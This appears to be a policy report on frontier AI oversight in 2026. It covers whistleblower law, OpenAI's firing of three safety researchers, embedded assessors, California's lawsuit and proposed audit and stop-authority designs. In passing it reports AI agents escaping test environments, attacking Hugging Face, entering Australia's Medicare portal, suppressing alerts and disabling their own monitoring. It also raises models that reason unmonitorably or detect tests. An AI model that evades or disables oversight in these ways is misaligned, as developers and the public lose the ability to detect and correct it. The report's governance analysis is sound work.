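California's SB 53 has added legal protection for whistleblowers since January 2026. Suppose an engineer who assesses a model's risks finds that it can switch off its own monitoring, but her managers still plan to use it internally. She may report this to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the company fires her and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her without the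 report.

The protection has gaps. It covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a colleague in sales who saw the same memo could not rely on it. It does not cover her if she tells journalists or nonprofit research groups. A developer could also do something reckless that falls well short of a catastrophe, and reporting that might not be protected.

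Employees take less personal risk when they speak out together. During 2026, staff at several developers signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to slow AI development. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she was one of 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier developers (post reproduced in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Few companies could dismiss a tenth of their staff without harming themselves. But signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so the number is weak evidence of how many would leave over a particular model. In the 2023 revolt, by contrast, about nine in ten OpenAI employees threatened to leave.

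### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Wang and her fellow researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. After their dismissal, the three wrote a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees, which they published on 8 October. The letter was therefore not the reason they lost their jobs, although some reports suggest it was. The dispute is about whether OpenAI was punishing them for earlier warnings.

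Those warnings were about monitoring models. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they act, so a monitor can check it for signs of deception. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of an influential paper on this method. Newer designs could let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers that nobody can read. In the letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring, to honour its promise to admit embedded assessors and to let its researchers keep talking to outside safety groups. Reporter.gr, citing CNBC, reports that they also called for a pause in developing models that would be harder to monitor.

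Korbak says a manager told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning for months about the loss of monitoring. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking any intellectual property. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three say they coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. They also say Wang told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, and that none of them was the source of a press report on OpenAI's less monitorable designs.

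OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It says an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the full statement. In it, the company's research leaders say the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their letter, but they do not say what the breach was. The company also says it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations.

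Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Employers often have good legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. But OpenAI could have given them written reasons privately, and Korbak says it did not. The Safety and Security Committee could ask for the investigation's findings and question both sides. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, has made a similar accusation. He says the company used a minor leak as a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* says several dozen former colleagues confirmed that the outside conversations OpenAI objected to were normal there.

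The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, and may decide to have none. The researchers asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would place little burden on the company and would also help the assessors it was about to admit.

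### What OpenAI promised its assessors

In September 2026 Altman promised that outside assessors would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The company had already tried a more limited arrangement. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers used OpenAI's devices and had staff with them on site. They found several new weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed not to reveal what OpenAI removed.

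The separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also short. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days on site over three visits. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered far worse than a human researcher's. Access to records is less useful when assessors lack the time and staff to read them.

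On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR chooses what to look for within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
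| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December; unpaid |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

These terms let the assessors see much less than an employee can. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organisation's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Most of the decisions in this report depend on whether it does. Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 comes closest to checking this, since OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results affect release decisions.

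The most serious limit is on the assessors' contact with staff. Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. A worried engineer therefore can't raise concerns with Apollo confidentially. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, adds that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. This could matter a great deal, because engineers who notice odd network traffic, as OpenAI's did in May, are more likely to mention it in a chat channel than in the records of a training run.

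OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It has reason for caution, because METR also works inside Anthropic and an assessor could carry valuable methods from one company to the other. But OpenAI could reduce that risk with confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before an assessor joins a rival, and the protocols it announced include waiting periods. The fear of leaks therefore does not by itself explain why the scope is so narrow.

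### Publication, payment and the power to stop

Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, but OpenAI sees them first and can request redactions. It is not allowed to remove one of Apollo's findings merely because it is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. A flaw in OpenAI's monitoring would be embarrassing and also useful to attackers, so OpenAI could have a genuine security reason to hide the kind of finding the public most needs. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before publication.

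Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders can't test for themselves. Both organisations can say publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the summer pilot. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

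Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI has paid some other outside testers, but said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that payment never depended on their findings. Even an unpaid assessor depends on the company to invite it back. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work. Goodfire may still find important faults, but readers should give its public verdicts less weight than those of an assessor with no such ties.

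Transluce's published terms give it no power to stop a training run or a release, and the tasks announced for the other three don't suggest that they have that power either. Transluce can, however, take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings. This may be the most valuable part of the agreement, because the committee can halt a release. When the committee became independent of management in 2024, it relied on company leaders to brief it on the tests of major models, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. Now it will also hear from people those leaders don't employ. Transluce's report could still arrive too late to affect a release, because OpenAI has not promised to hold back any model until an assessment is finished.

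Anthropic appears to have given its assessors more access. In October it granted six METR researchers employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people would struggle even to read everything an employee can see. Another difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Employee-level access lets an assessor see more but gives it no power to stop the company, since ordinary employees can't block a release either.

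### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI the same day the company announced its four assessors. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. He had sent the company a subpoena in September, and his office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

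Bonta's two main claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance and that it deceived the public. In California law, a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the rights of a whole community. Bonta argues that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without enough supervision, and that the attack was therefore foreseeable. On the deception claim, CBS News reports his allegation that the company had promised strict controls and constant oversight of its tests while its staff ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping.

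The nuisance claim is the more ambitious of the two. States have used this kind of claim against makers of lead paint and opioids, with mixed results. Those products had harmed very large numbers of people, but the agents here attacked one company, and OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards. A judge might decide that the danger has passed or was never widespread enough. Bonta argues that the problem continues, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

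The deception claim requires less proof. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that any particular person relied on them and lost money. If Bonta wins on this claim alone, developers may supervise their tests better or promise less. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a similar national ban on deceptive business practices and has its own inquiry into AI developers. It can demand documents before it accuses anyone.

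Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes. The changes would matter more than the money, since OpenAI was testing the agents rather than selling them and the profits would be hard to calculate. A judge could, for example, forbid certain tests until an outside expert had approved the safeguards. No assessor or safety law now imposes such a condition on OpenAI's internal work. Most of the lawsuits against the company concern people who used ChatGPT, including claims by at least eight states that it harmed children or gave dangerous advice. California's case could establish that a developer is also responsible for a model it never released.

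OpenAI responds that it has investigated the incidents openly and is still cooperating with Bonta's office. Its complaint that the state is singling it out is a weak legal defence, because competitors' faults don't excuse a company. The complaint is a better argument about fairness and policy, since a court order would bind only OpenAI, leaving its rivals free to test models as before.

Courts usually take months to decide whether a case like this can proceed and years to reach a final judgment, so these claims are still untested. When Bonta sued, four months after the attack, OpenAI had already released a new flagship model. But the case may produce useful information long before a verdict, because both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Much of what outsiders know about Altman's dismissal and Amodei's talks with the Pentagon came out through lawsuits.

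Suing is also politically risky for the state. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. A future attorney general might be less willing to sue companies that are such an important source of revenue.

### Liability and the supervision of a charity

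Bonta's lawsuit is separate from his supervision of OpenAI's charity, the OpenAI Foundation. That supervision led to the company's 2025 commitments and covers whether the foundation's assets and its control of the company serve its mission. The lawsuit concerns whether a business endangered or misled the public, and Bonta could bring the same claims against Anthropic, Google or any other developer.

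A company can fail either test while passing the other. Suppose OpenAI's directors considered only the mission when they approved a series of tests, the safety committee reviewed the tests, and an agent still broke into a hospital's computers. OpenAI would have kept its governance commitments but might still be liable for the danger. Now suppose the directors delayed a safeguard because it would reduce revenue, and nobody was harmed. There might be no basis for a nuisance claim, but the directors would have broken the promise to consider only the mission on safety questions. Bonta, or his counterpart in Delaware, could go to court to enforce that promise without waiting for an accident.

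Supervision of the charity therefore applies to the decision itself, while liability applies mostly to its consequences. If documents from the lawsuit showed that directors had weighed revenue against safety when they approved the July tests, Bonta could also use them to enforce the 2025 commitments.

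## Proposals for the design of decision-making

OpenAI's outside assessors will not check whether the company follows its own safety rules, and courts usually act too late. Researchers have proposed several ways to bring that check, and the power to act on its findings, closer to the decision. Most of these proposals adapt practices from banks, public agencies and dangerous industries.

### Three lines of defence

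Most listed companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. Operating staff make the product and manage its risks. Risk staff, who include lawyers and compliance officers, advise them and challenge their work. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board rather than to management. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this model to AI companies. For model M, a research lead would be responsible for the risks, a chief risk officer's team would question the tests, and the auditors would check whether the testing and the questioning were adequate.

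The arrangement is meant to catch dangers that one team may wrongly assume another has dealt with. It should also help the board, whose outside directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them only what they want to hear. The chief risk officer would tell the directors how dangerous M was, and the head of internal audit would tell them how far to trust that report.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) adds that auditors could attend discussions of test results, interview staff and read documents to check whether a company follows its safety framework. He argues that the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough, because a pause costs so much. Employees could also take their concerns to the auditors, whereas reports under OpenAI's whistleblowing policy go through its legal team.

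*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of a model, the systems around it and the company's decision-making. An audit of the model measures the danger most directly, but it is expensive and soon out of date because attackers keep finding new techniques. An audit of decision-making is cheaper and stays valid for longer. Auditors would check, for example, whether M's release followed the company's rules and whether anyone overrode them.

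Annual audits would be too slow, since major releases come about every 110 days. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different subjects at different frequencies and having an in-house head of audit bring in outside specialists. The head of audit could see material too sensitive to share with the specialists.

There is little evidence that the three lines work. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 per cent said their organisation used the three lines, but Schuett found no good study of whether they reduce risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is slightly better. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinationals in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, though perceived risk may differ from actual risk.

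Critics say that auditors often arrive too late or side with management, and that when several people are in charge, no one takes responsibility. Schuett replies that these faults come from how companies set up the arrangement and whom they appoint. That may be true, but this reply makes the design hard to test, because its defenders can blame any failure on poor implementation.

The White House accord calls for internal teams and board committees close to what Schuett proposed, so there will soon be some experience of how they work in practice. But a team's reports to the committee will be less trustworthy if the chief executive can dismiss the head of the team.

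### Ethics boards

A company can also appoint a separate board to advise on its hardest decisions or make them. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out five design choices: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, resources, and decision process, including whether its decisions bind the company. They note that several such boards have failed.

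Google dissolved an outside advisory council in April 2019, nine days after announcing it, because employees objected to one of the members. Axon, which makes Taser weapons, had an AI ethics board that advised against putting Tasers on drones. In 2022 the chief executive announced the drones anyway. Nine members resigned, which had some influence on the company's decision to suspend the project.

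Making the board's rulings binding would solve that problem, but part-time outsiders could then block a useful product they did not fully understand. As with other vetoes, the case for binding rulings is strongest when the company's decision is irreversible, so the board could only advise on other decisions.

### Safety staff with protected jobs

A veto is of little use if the people who hold it depend on the chief executive for their jobs and information. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) found this weakness in OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as it stood that year. Management chose the group's members after consulting the board, replaced them yearly and could dismiss them freely. Yet the board relied on the group for the information it needed to check management.

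Caputo's proposal is modeled on the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause, such as misconduct. The bank funds itself from interest on the securities it holds. Under the proposal, an AI company's board would ratify the appointment of senior safety staff, management could dismiss them only for cause, and a separate fund would pay for their work even if the company stopped growing.

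The protection depends on who decides what counts as cause for dismissal. OpenAI alleged that the three safety researchers it dismissed had broken rules, and most employers would consider such a breach sufficient cause. A rule like Caputo's would have helped the researchers only if OpenAI had needed to prove the breach to someone outside management, such as its Safety and Security Committee.

Protected staff can also slow a company down, and a bad appointment is hard to undo. American courts have become less willing to accept independent agencies because they limit an elected president. Caputo replies that there is more reason to protect safety staff than agency officials, because a president still serves the public, whereas a chief executive also has to serve investors. He accepts that companies would still need outside regulation. Fixed terms limit the harm from a bad appointment, though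 their length matters, and Anthropic's trustees serve for only one year at a time.

### Audits with stated levels of confidence

Even well-protected staff work for the company, so outsiders may not believe them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of whole companies, covering their models, computing hardware and decision-making.

The proposal responds partly to the common mistake of treating a finding about one product as if it applied to the whole company. An auditor may correctly report that a public chatbot is well protected while the company runs an experimental model with fewer safeguards elsewhere. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was such a model. Each audit would therefore state one of four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much it could have missed.

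| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors can see | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, mainly through its ordinary interface, and some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal records, interviews and some of the models' inner workings | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs |
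| High | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Any system, person or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| Very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident hardware records and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

After a limited audit of M, the auditors might report that M did not reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack in three weeks of testing. A moderate audit would let them repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that executives had followed the release procedure.

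Brundage and colleagues recommend limited audits for all frontier developers and, soon, moderate audits for the leading ones. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first limited audits. In January 2026 they expected moderate audits to be feasible by the middle of the year and the two levels above that in 2027 at the earliest. Anthropic has since given METR employee-level access, but an audit's level also depends on how the auditors use it.

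Auditors who want to be hired again may go easy on a client. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts before both firms collapsed. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving to or from a developer. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and at the high level someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to supervise the auditors, like the one the United States created after Enron. Companies of this size can easily pay the fees, but trained auditors and secure ways to share secrets are harder to find.

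### A register of decisions

An audit can establish that a company followed its procedure without showing who was responsible for the result. The October 2026 proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues is meant to prevent committees from obscuring who is responsible for a decision. Every important decision would have a named owner, and staff would have to record it in a register before anyone acted on it. Someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on approval would have to challenge it first. An independent supervisor would read the full entry. The public would get a summary that leaves out the challenger's name so that junior staff could object safely.

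The entry below is for the release of M on 10 March. All the details are invented.

| Part | Full entry | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | M broke into 14 of 40 practice networks. Safeguards stopped 96 per cent of prohibited requests. Nobody tested tasks longer than two hours. | M has considerable cyber skills. Staff tested its safeguards, but not on long tasks. |
| Challenge | On 2 March a security engineer asked for a 30-day delay to test long tasks. Accepted in part: M launches without agent mode, in which it works alone for hours. | One challenge, which changed the decision |
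| Decision owner | Maria Lind, chief product officer, 6 March | Maria Lind, 6 March |
| Reversibility | Staff can end access within an hour, as they did in a drill on 20 February. They cannot recall attack code that users already have. | The company can end access but cannot undo every harm. Last drill: 20 February |
| Outcome, added 10 June | On day 19 users got past a safeguard, and staff fixed it in six hours. Tests of long tasks found another weakness, so agent mode remains off. | One incident, fixed the same day; agent mode remains off |

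The entry would protect Lind from unfair blame as well as expose her to criticism. She disclosed what nobody had tested, answered the engineer's objection in writing and held back the function it concerned, so a reviewer should not blame her just because users later got past a safeguard. If she had ignored the objection without giving a reason, she would deserve criticism even if nothing had gone wrong. A similar entry for GPT-6.1 Astra would show who made the decision and whether the Safety Advisory Group considered the model.

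A named owner may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Lind might block a useful model because few people would blame her for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that reviewers should judge how she made the decision, not the outcome, but they admit that this only reduces the problem. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

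### A supervisor who can stop the company

The supervisor who reads the register could also act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a team that works inside the developer, as embedded assessors do, but has independent funding and stop authority. All participating developers would pay into a common fund, so none would pay its own supervisor directly. Concerns would go first to a named executive, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

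The supervisor could halt only actions on a short published list. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest three: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability level, and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. If the supervisor used an emergency stop, only the independent body could extend it, and the developer could appeal quickly.

A developer facing a halt to years of work might leave the agreement or move the work abroad. To make this harder, investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could refuse to deal with unsupervised developers, though Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that only a law would bind unwilling developers. The supervisor might also be too timid. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. The supervisor would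 therefore have to record its decisions not to act, and someone else would review them.

### Time to build and time to check

A supervisor's authority to stop a model is of little use if the supervisor understands the model only after the company has replaced it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 100 days and one team needs 140 days to review each. The team would fall another 40 days behind with each model and would finish its fourth review 260 days after that model was ready. By then the developer would have finished two more. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but each review would still end 40 days after the next model was ready.

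The two figures don't measure the quality of a review, since its length doesn't determine how good it is. A developer could also make itself look better by starting to measure building time late. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore treat the figures only as a warning and propose that the supervisor keep them. Developers would also publish in advance which checks they must finish before the next step. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before it uses a new model in certain research is simpler, but a fixed wait can end before the checks are finished.

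### Authority over each action

All these designs concern the developer, but a customer's agent may take thousands of actions that the developer never sees. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) argues that the organisation deploying a model should have the final say over each important action, because it knows the circumstances and bears the consequences. For example, if a law firm's agent is about to send a file to an outside expert, the model's developer cannot know whether the firm has approved that expert or whether the file is confidential.

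The developer would still decide whether to release M and which dangerous abilities to restrict. The law firm would set rules for its agent's actions, require a person to approve the sensitive ones and keep proof of what happened. That proof would have to remain usable if the firm changed supplier. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. He also finds that official guidance in the United States, Singapore and Japan gives deployers much of the responsibility, while the EU puts more of it on developers.

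Deployers may not recognise a dangerous capability, and some will be careless. Wang concedes that developers should therefore set minimum safeguards, and that developers and deployers should both have to agree to any action that combines catastrophic and local risks. He also acknowledges that he is close to the record-keeping system he recommends.

His argument is weakest when the consequences fall on someone other than the deployer. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, the department was the deployer, but the people under surveillance would have borne much of the harm. The argument also adds no check on internal deployment, where the same company is both developer and deployer.

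### Acting alone, by contract or by law

| Design | What a company can do alone | What needs a contract | What needs a law | Tried at AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Create the team and have it report to the board | Use of outside specialists | A duty on every developer | Partly; in 2022 large technology companies had auditors, who often neglected AI's risks to society |
| Ethics board | Appoint it and ask its advice | Decisions that management cannot ignore | A duty on every developer | Yes, with several failures |
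| Protected safety staff | Adopt rules on appointment and dismissal | Protection that a later board cannot withdraw | Protection at every developer | Only in part, through OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
| Graded audits | Invite auditors | Access, confidentiality and publication | Compulsory audits and official standards | Limited audits, in early pilots |
| Decision register | Keep it and publish summaries | Full access for a supervisor | A duty on every developer | No public example |
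| Supervisor with stop authority | Publish who can now stop what | The outsider's power to stop | Power over developers that refuse to sign | No |
| Times to build and check | Publish both, with the rule for the next step | Measurement by an outsider | A compulsory pause when checks are unfinished | No |
| Deployer's final authority | As a customer, approve its own agents' actions | Limits agreed with the developer | Uses that no contract may allow | Some customers approve actions; Wang's system is new |

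A company can also make some of its own rules enforceable. If the safety framework that California requires included a commitment to keep a decision register, the state could fine the company for failing to keep one.

Most of the untried designs are based on analogies with other industries. The three lines and the resident supervisor come from finance, and the levels of assurance draw on financial auditing, aviation and nuclear power. Protection for staff who object resembles the rules for nuclear workers who report hazards. The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about self-checking. American regulators let Boeing check much of its own work on the plane, and 346 people died in two crashes.

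Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty such precedents but call them illustrations, not evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Bank supervisors have authority mainly within their own country. A carmaker can recall a faulty car, but an AI company cannot recall published weights. An aircraft behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected, while a model may detect a test and behave differently.

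If one developer accepted an outside stop before its rivals did, it might be the only one to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the contract take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, as many treaties do. Competition law could still be an obstacle.

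## Criteria for judging a decision

Even with a register or an audit to read, reviewers need standards for judging a developer's decision. The outcome is a poor standard because it depends partly on luck. Suppose one developer tests a model thoroughly, judges that the remaining 1 per cent chance of a serious accident is worth taking, and the accident happens. Another developer releases a model without testing it and has no accident. A reviewer who looked only at results would rate the second developer's decision higher.

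Results become more informative as decisions accumulate. If a developer claims that each release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident, and two of its next ten releases cause one, the claim is probably wrong, because if it were true, the chance of two or more accidents in ten releases would be about 1 in 22,000. But nobody should wait for repeated catastrophes, so outsiders need criteria they can apply to what the company knew, or could have known, when it decided. Substantive criteria concern whether the choice was good, procedural criteria concern how the company reached it, and legitimacy criteria concern whether a company should have made it at all.

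### Substance

A reviewer should start with the benefit and harm a company could expect from each option, including doing nothing. A model that finds software flaws could help attackers, but while it stays inside the company, defenders can't use it to find and repair those flaws. The reviewer should also ask how much of the harm would happen anyway. If the company discounted the harm because rivals would release similar models, the reviewer should check whether it discounted the benefit for the same reason.

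Reversibility matters most when these estimates are uncertain, because a company that can change its decision can correct a mistake. This usually favours restricted access over open weights. But withholding is not always reversible. If defenders needed a six-month head start and rivals' models arrive in the meantime, a later release can no longer provide it.

The last substantive question is who bears the risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that two established standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, which covers any organisation's activities, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. A company that used only the first definition might count a lawsuit as a risk but overlook injuries to people who cannot sue.

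### Procedure

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that reviewers check whether the company disclosed its evidence, stated its uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and did not retaliate against whoever raised them. They add that anyone who claims a system is safe should say what would show that it isn't. A company that writes this down before testing cannot easily change the standard afterwards.

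Reviewers should also compare the decision with the company's earlier promises. A company can have good reasons to change a promise, but it should explain them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, since revised) contrasts two cases. Anthropic published long explanations when it dropped its pledge to pause. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and gave no clear justification.

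Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, the duty to explain a decision, from accountability, which also requires that a bad explanation can have consequences. Dario Amodei explains Anthropic's decisions at length, but few people could penalise him for a bad explanation. Formal structures can be similarly misleading, because an organisation may set up a committee to look respectable and then ignore it. Reviewers therefore need evidence that the committee has changed something.

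### Legitimacy

A company normally has the right to decide what it sells and to whom. It has a weaker claim to decide how much risk of catastrophe everyone else should accept, since most of them never bought its product and none can vote out its directors. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development if competitors in several countries did the same. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the proposals don't specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge. If companies settled these questions among themselves, they would be making public policy.

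Whoever decides should have authority under known rules, give reasons and allow those affected to challenge the result. Government decisions are not automatically more legitimate than company decisions. The order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market had legal force but contained no details of the concern behind it, and the White House kept its testing framework secret.

### When the criteria conflict

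A careful procedure can lead to a harmful result. OpenAI wrote down the assumptions behind its September training run, and an agent still reached the live internet because one of them was false. An accident like this is a good reason to change the procedure, but not to blame the people who followed it unless they skipped a check or ignored a warning.

Withholding a model can protect the public, but it can also concentrate power. A developer that keeps a model to itself can use it to study other companies' software or to build the next model. The case for withholding a more capable model may be stronger, but that model also gives a greater advantage to the only company that has it. A company can ease this conflict by letting an independent body choose the users. It can also set a date when the restriction ends unless someone renews it and gives reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose such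 expiry dates for AI agents' standing instructions.

More procedure can also make a decision worse. OpenAI waited to establish the facts of the Medicare incident before telling the Australian government, which needed to know at once.

There is no formula for weighing these criteria against each other. As with vetoes, it seems reasonable to demand the most from the decision procedure when a decision is irreversible and the public bears the risk. A mediocre procedure does less damage if the company can undo the decision within days.

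### How much risk is acceptable

Even a company that estimates benefit and harm honestly has to decide how much risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues examined 12 developers' safety frameworks and found none that stated this limit as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI sets its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Meta lists outcomes it wants to prevent, but its threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of them, which depends on what other tools exist.

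These statements can't be compared without probabilities, which neither xAI nor OpenAI has published. xAI could be accepting more risk than OpenAI even though it names a smaller disaster and so looks stricter. For example, using invented probabilities, if xAI accepted a 1 in 100 chance each year of an event that kills 100 people, it would be accepting one expected death a year. If OpenAI accepted a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an event that kills 2,000, it would be accepting 0.02.

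Setting a figure for acceptable risk is hard partly because frontier AI has no long record of accidents. Aircraft makers aim to keep each kind of catastrophic failure below about one in a billion flight hours, and they can compare that target with decades of flight data. A developer's tests may show that a model can help with an attack, but not how likely someone is to use it for one. Google DeepMind has made one of its thresholds less precise. It once gave a doubling of the rate of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, but the current version of the threshold compares the pace only with "historical rates".

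An agreed limit for each release would still leave the total risk open. Suppose that six developers each release a major model every 110 days and that every release carries an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. They would make about 200 releases in ten years, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18, or about 18 per cent.

A risk that looks small to each company could be unacceptable to the public. Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign that developers seek outside guidance when they set limits on acceptable risk.

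### What the ratings measure

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored each company's framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion from its peers would score 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance, where the median was 20 per cent. Much better governance rules therefore already exist, but they are spread across different companies.

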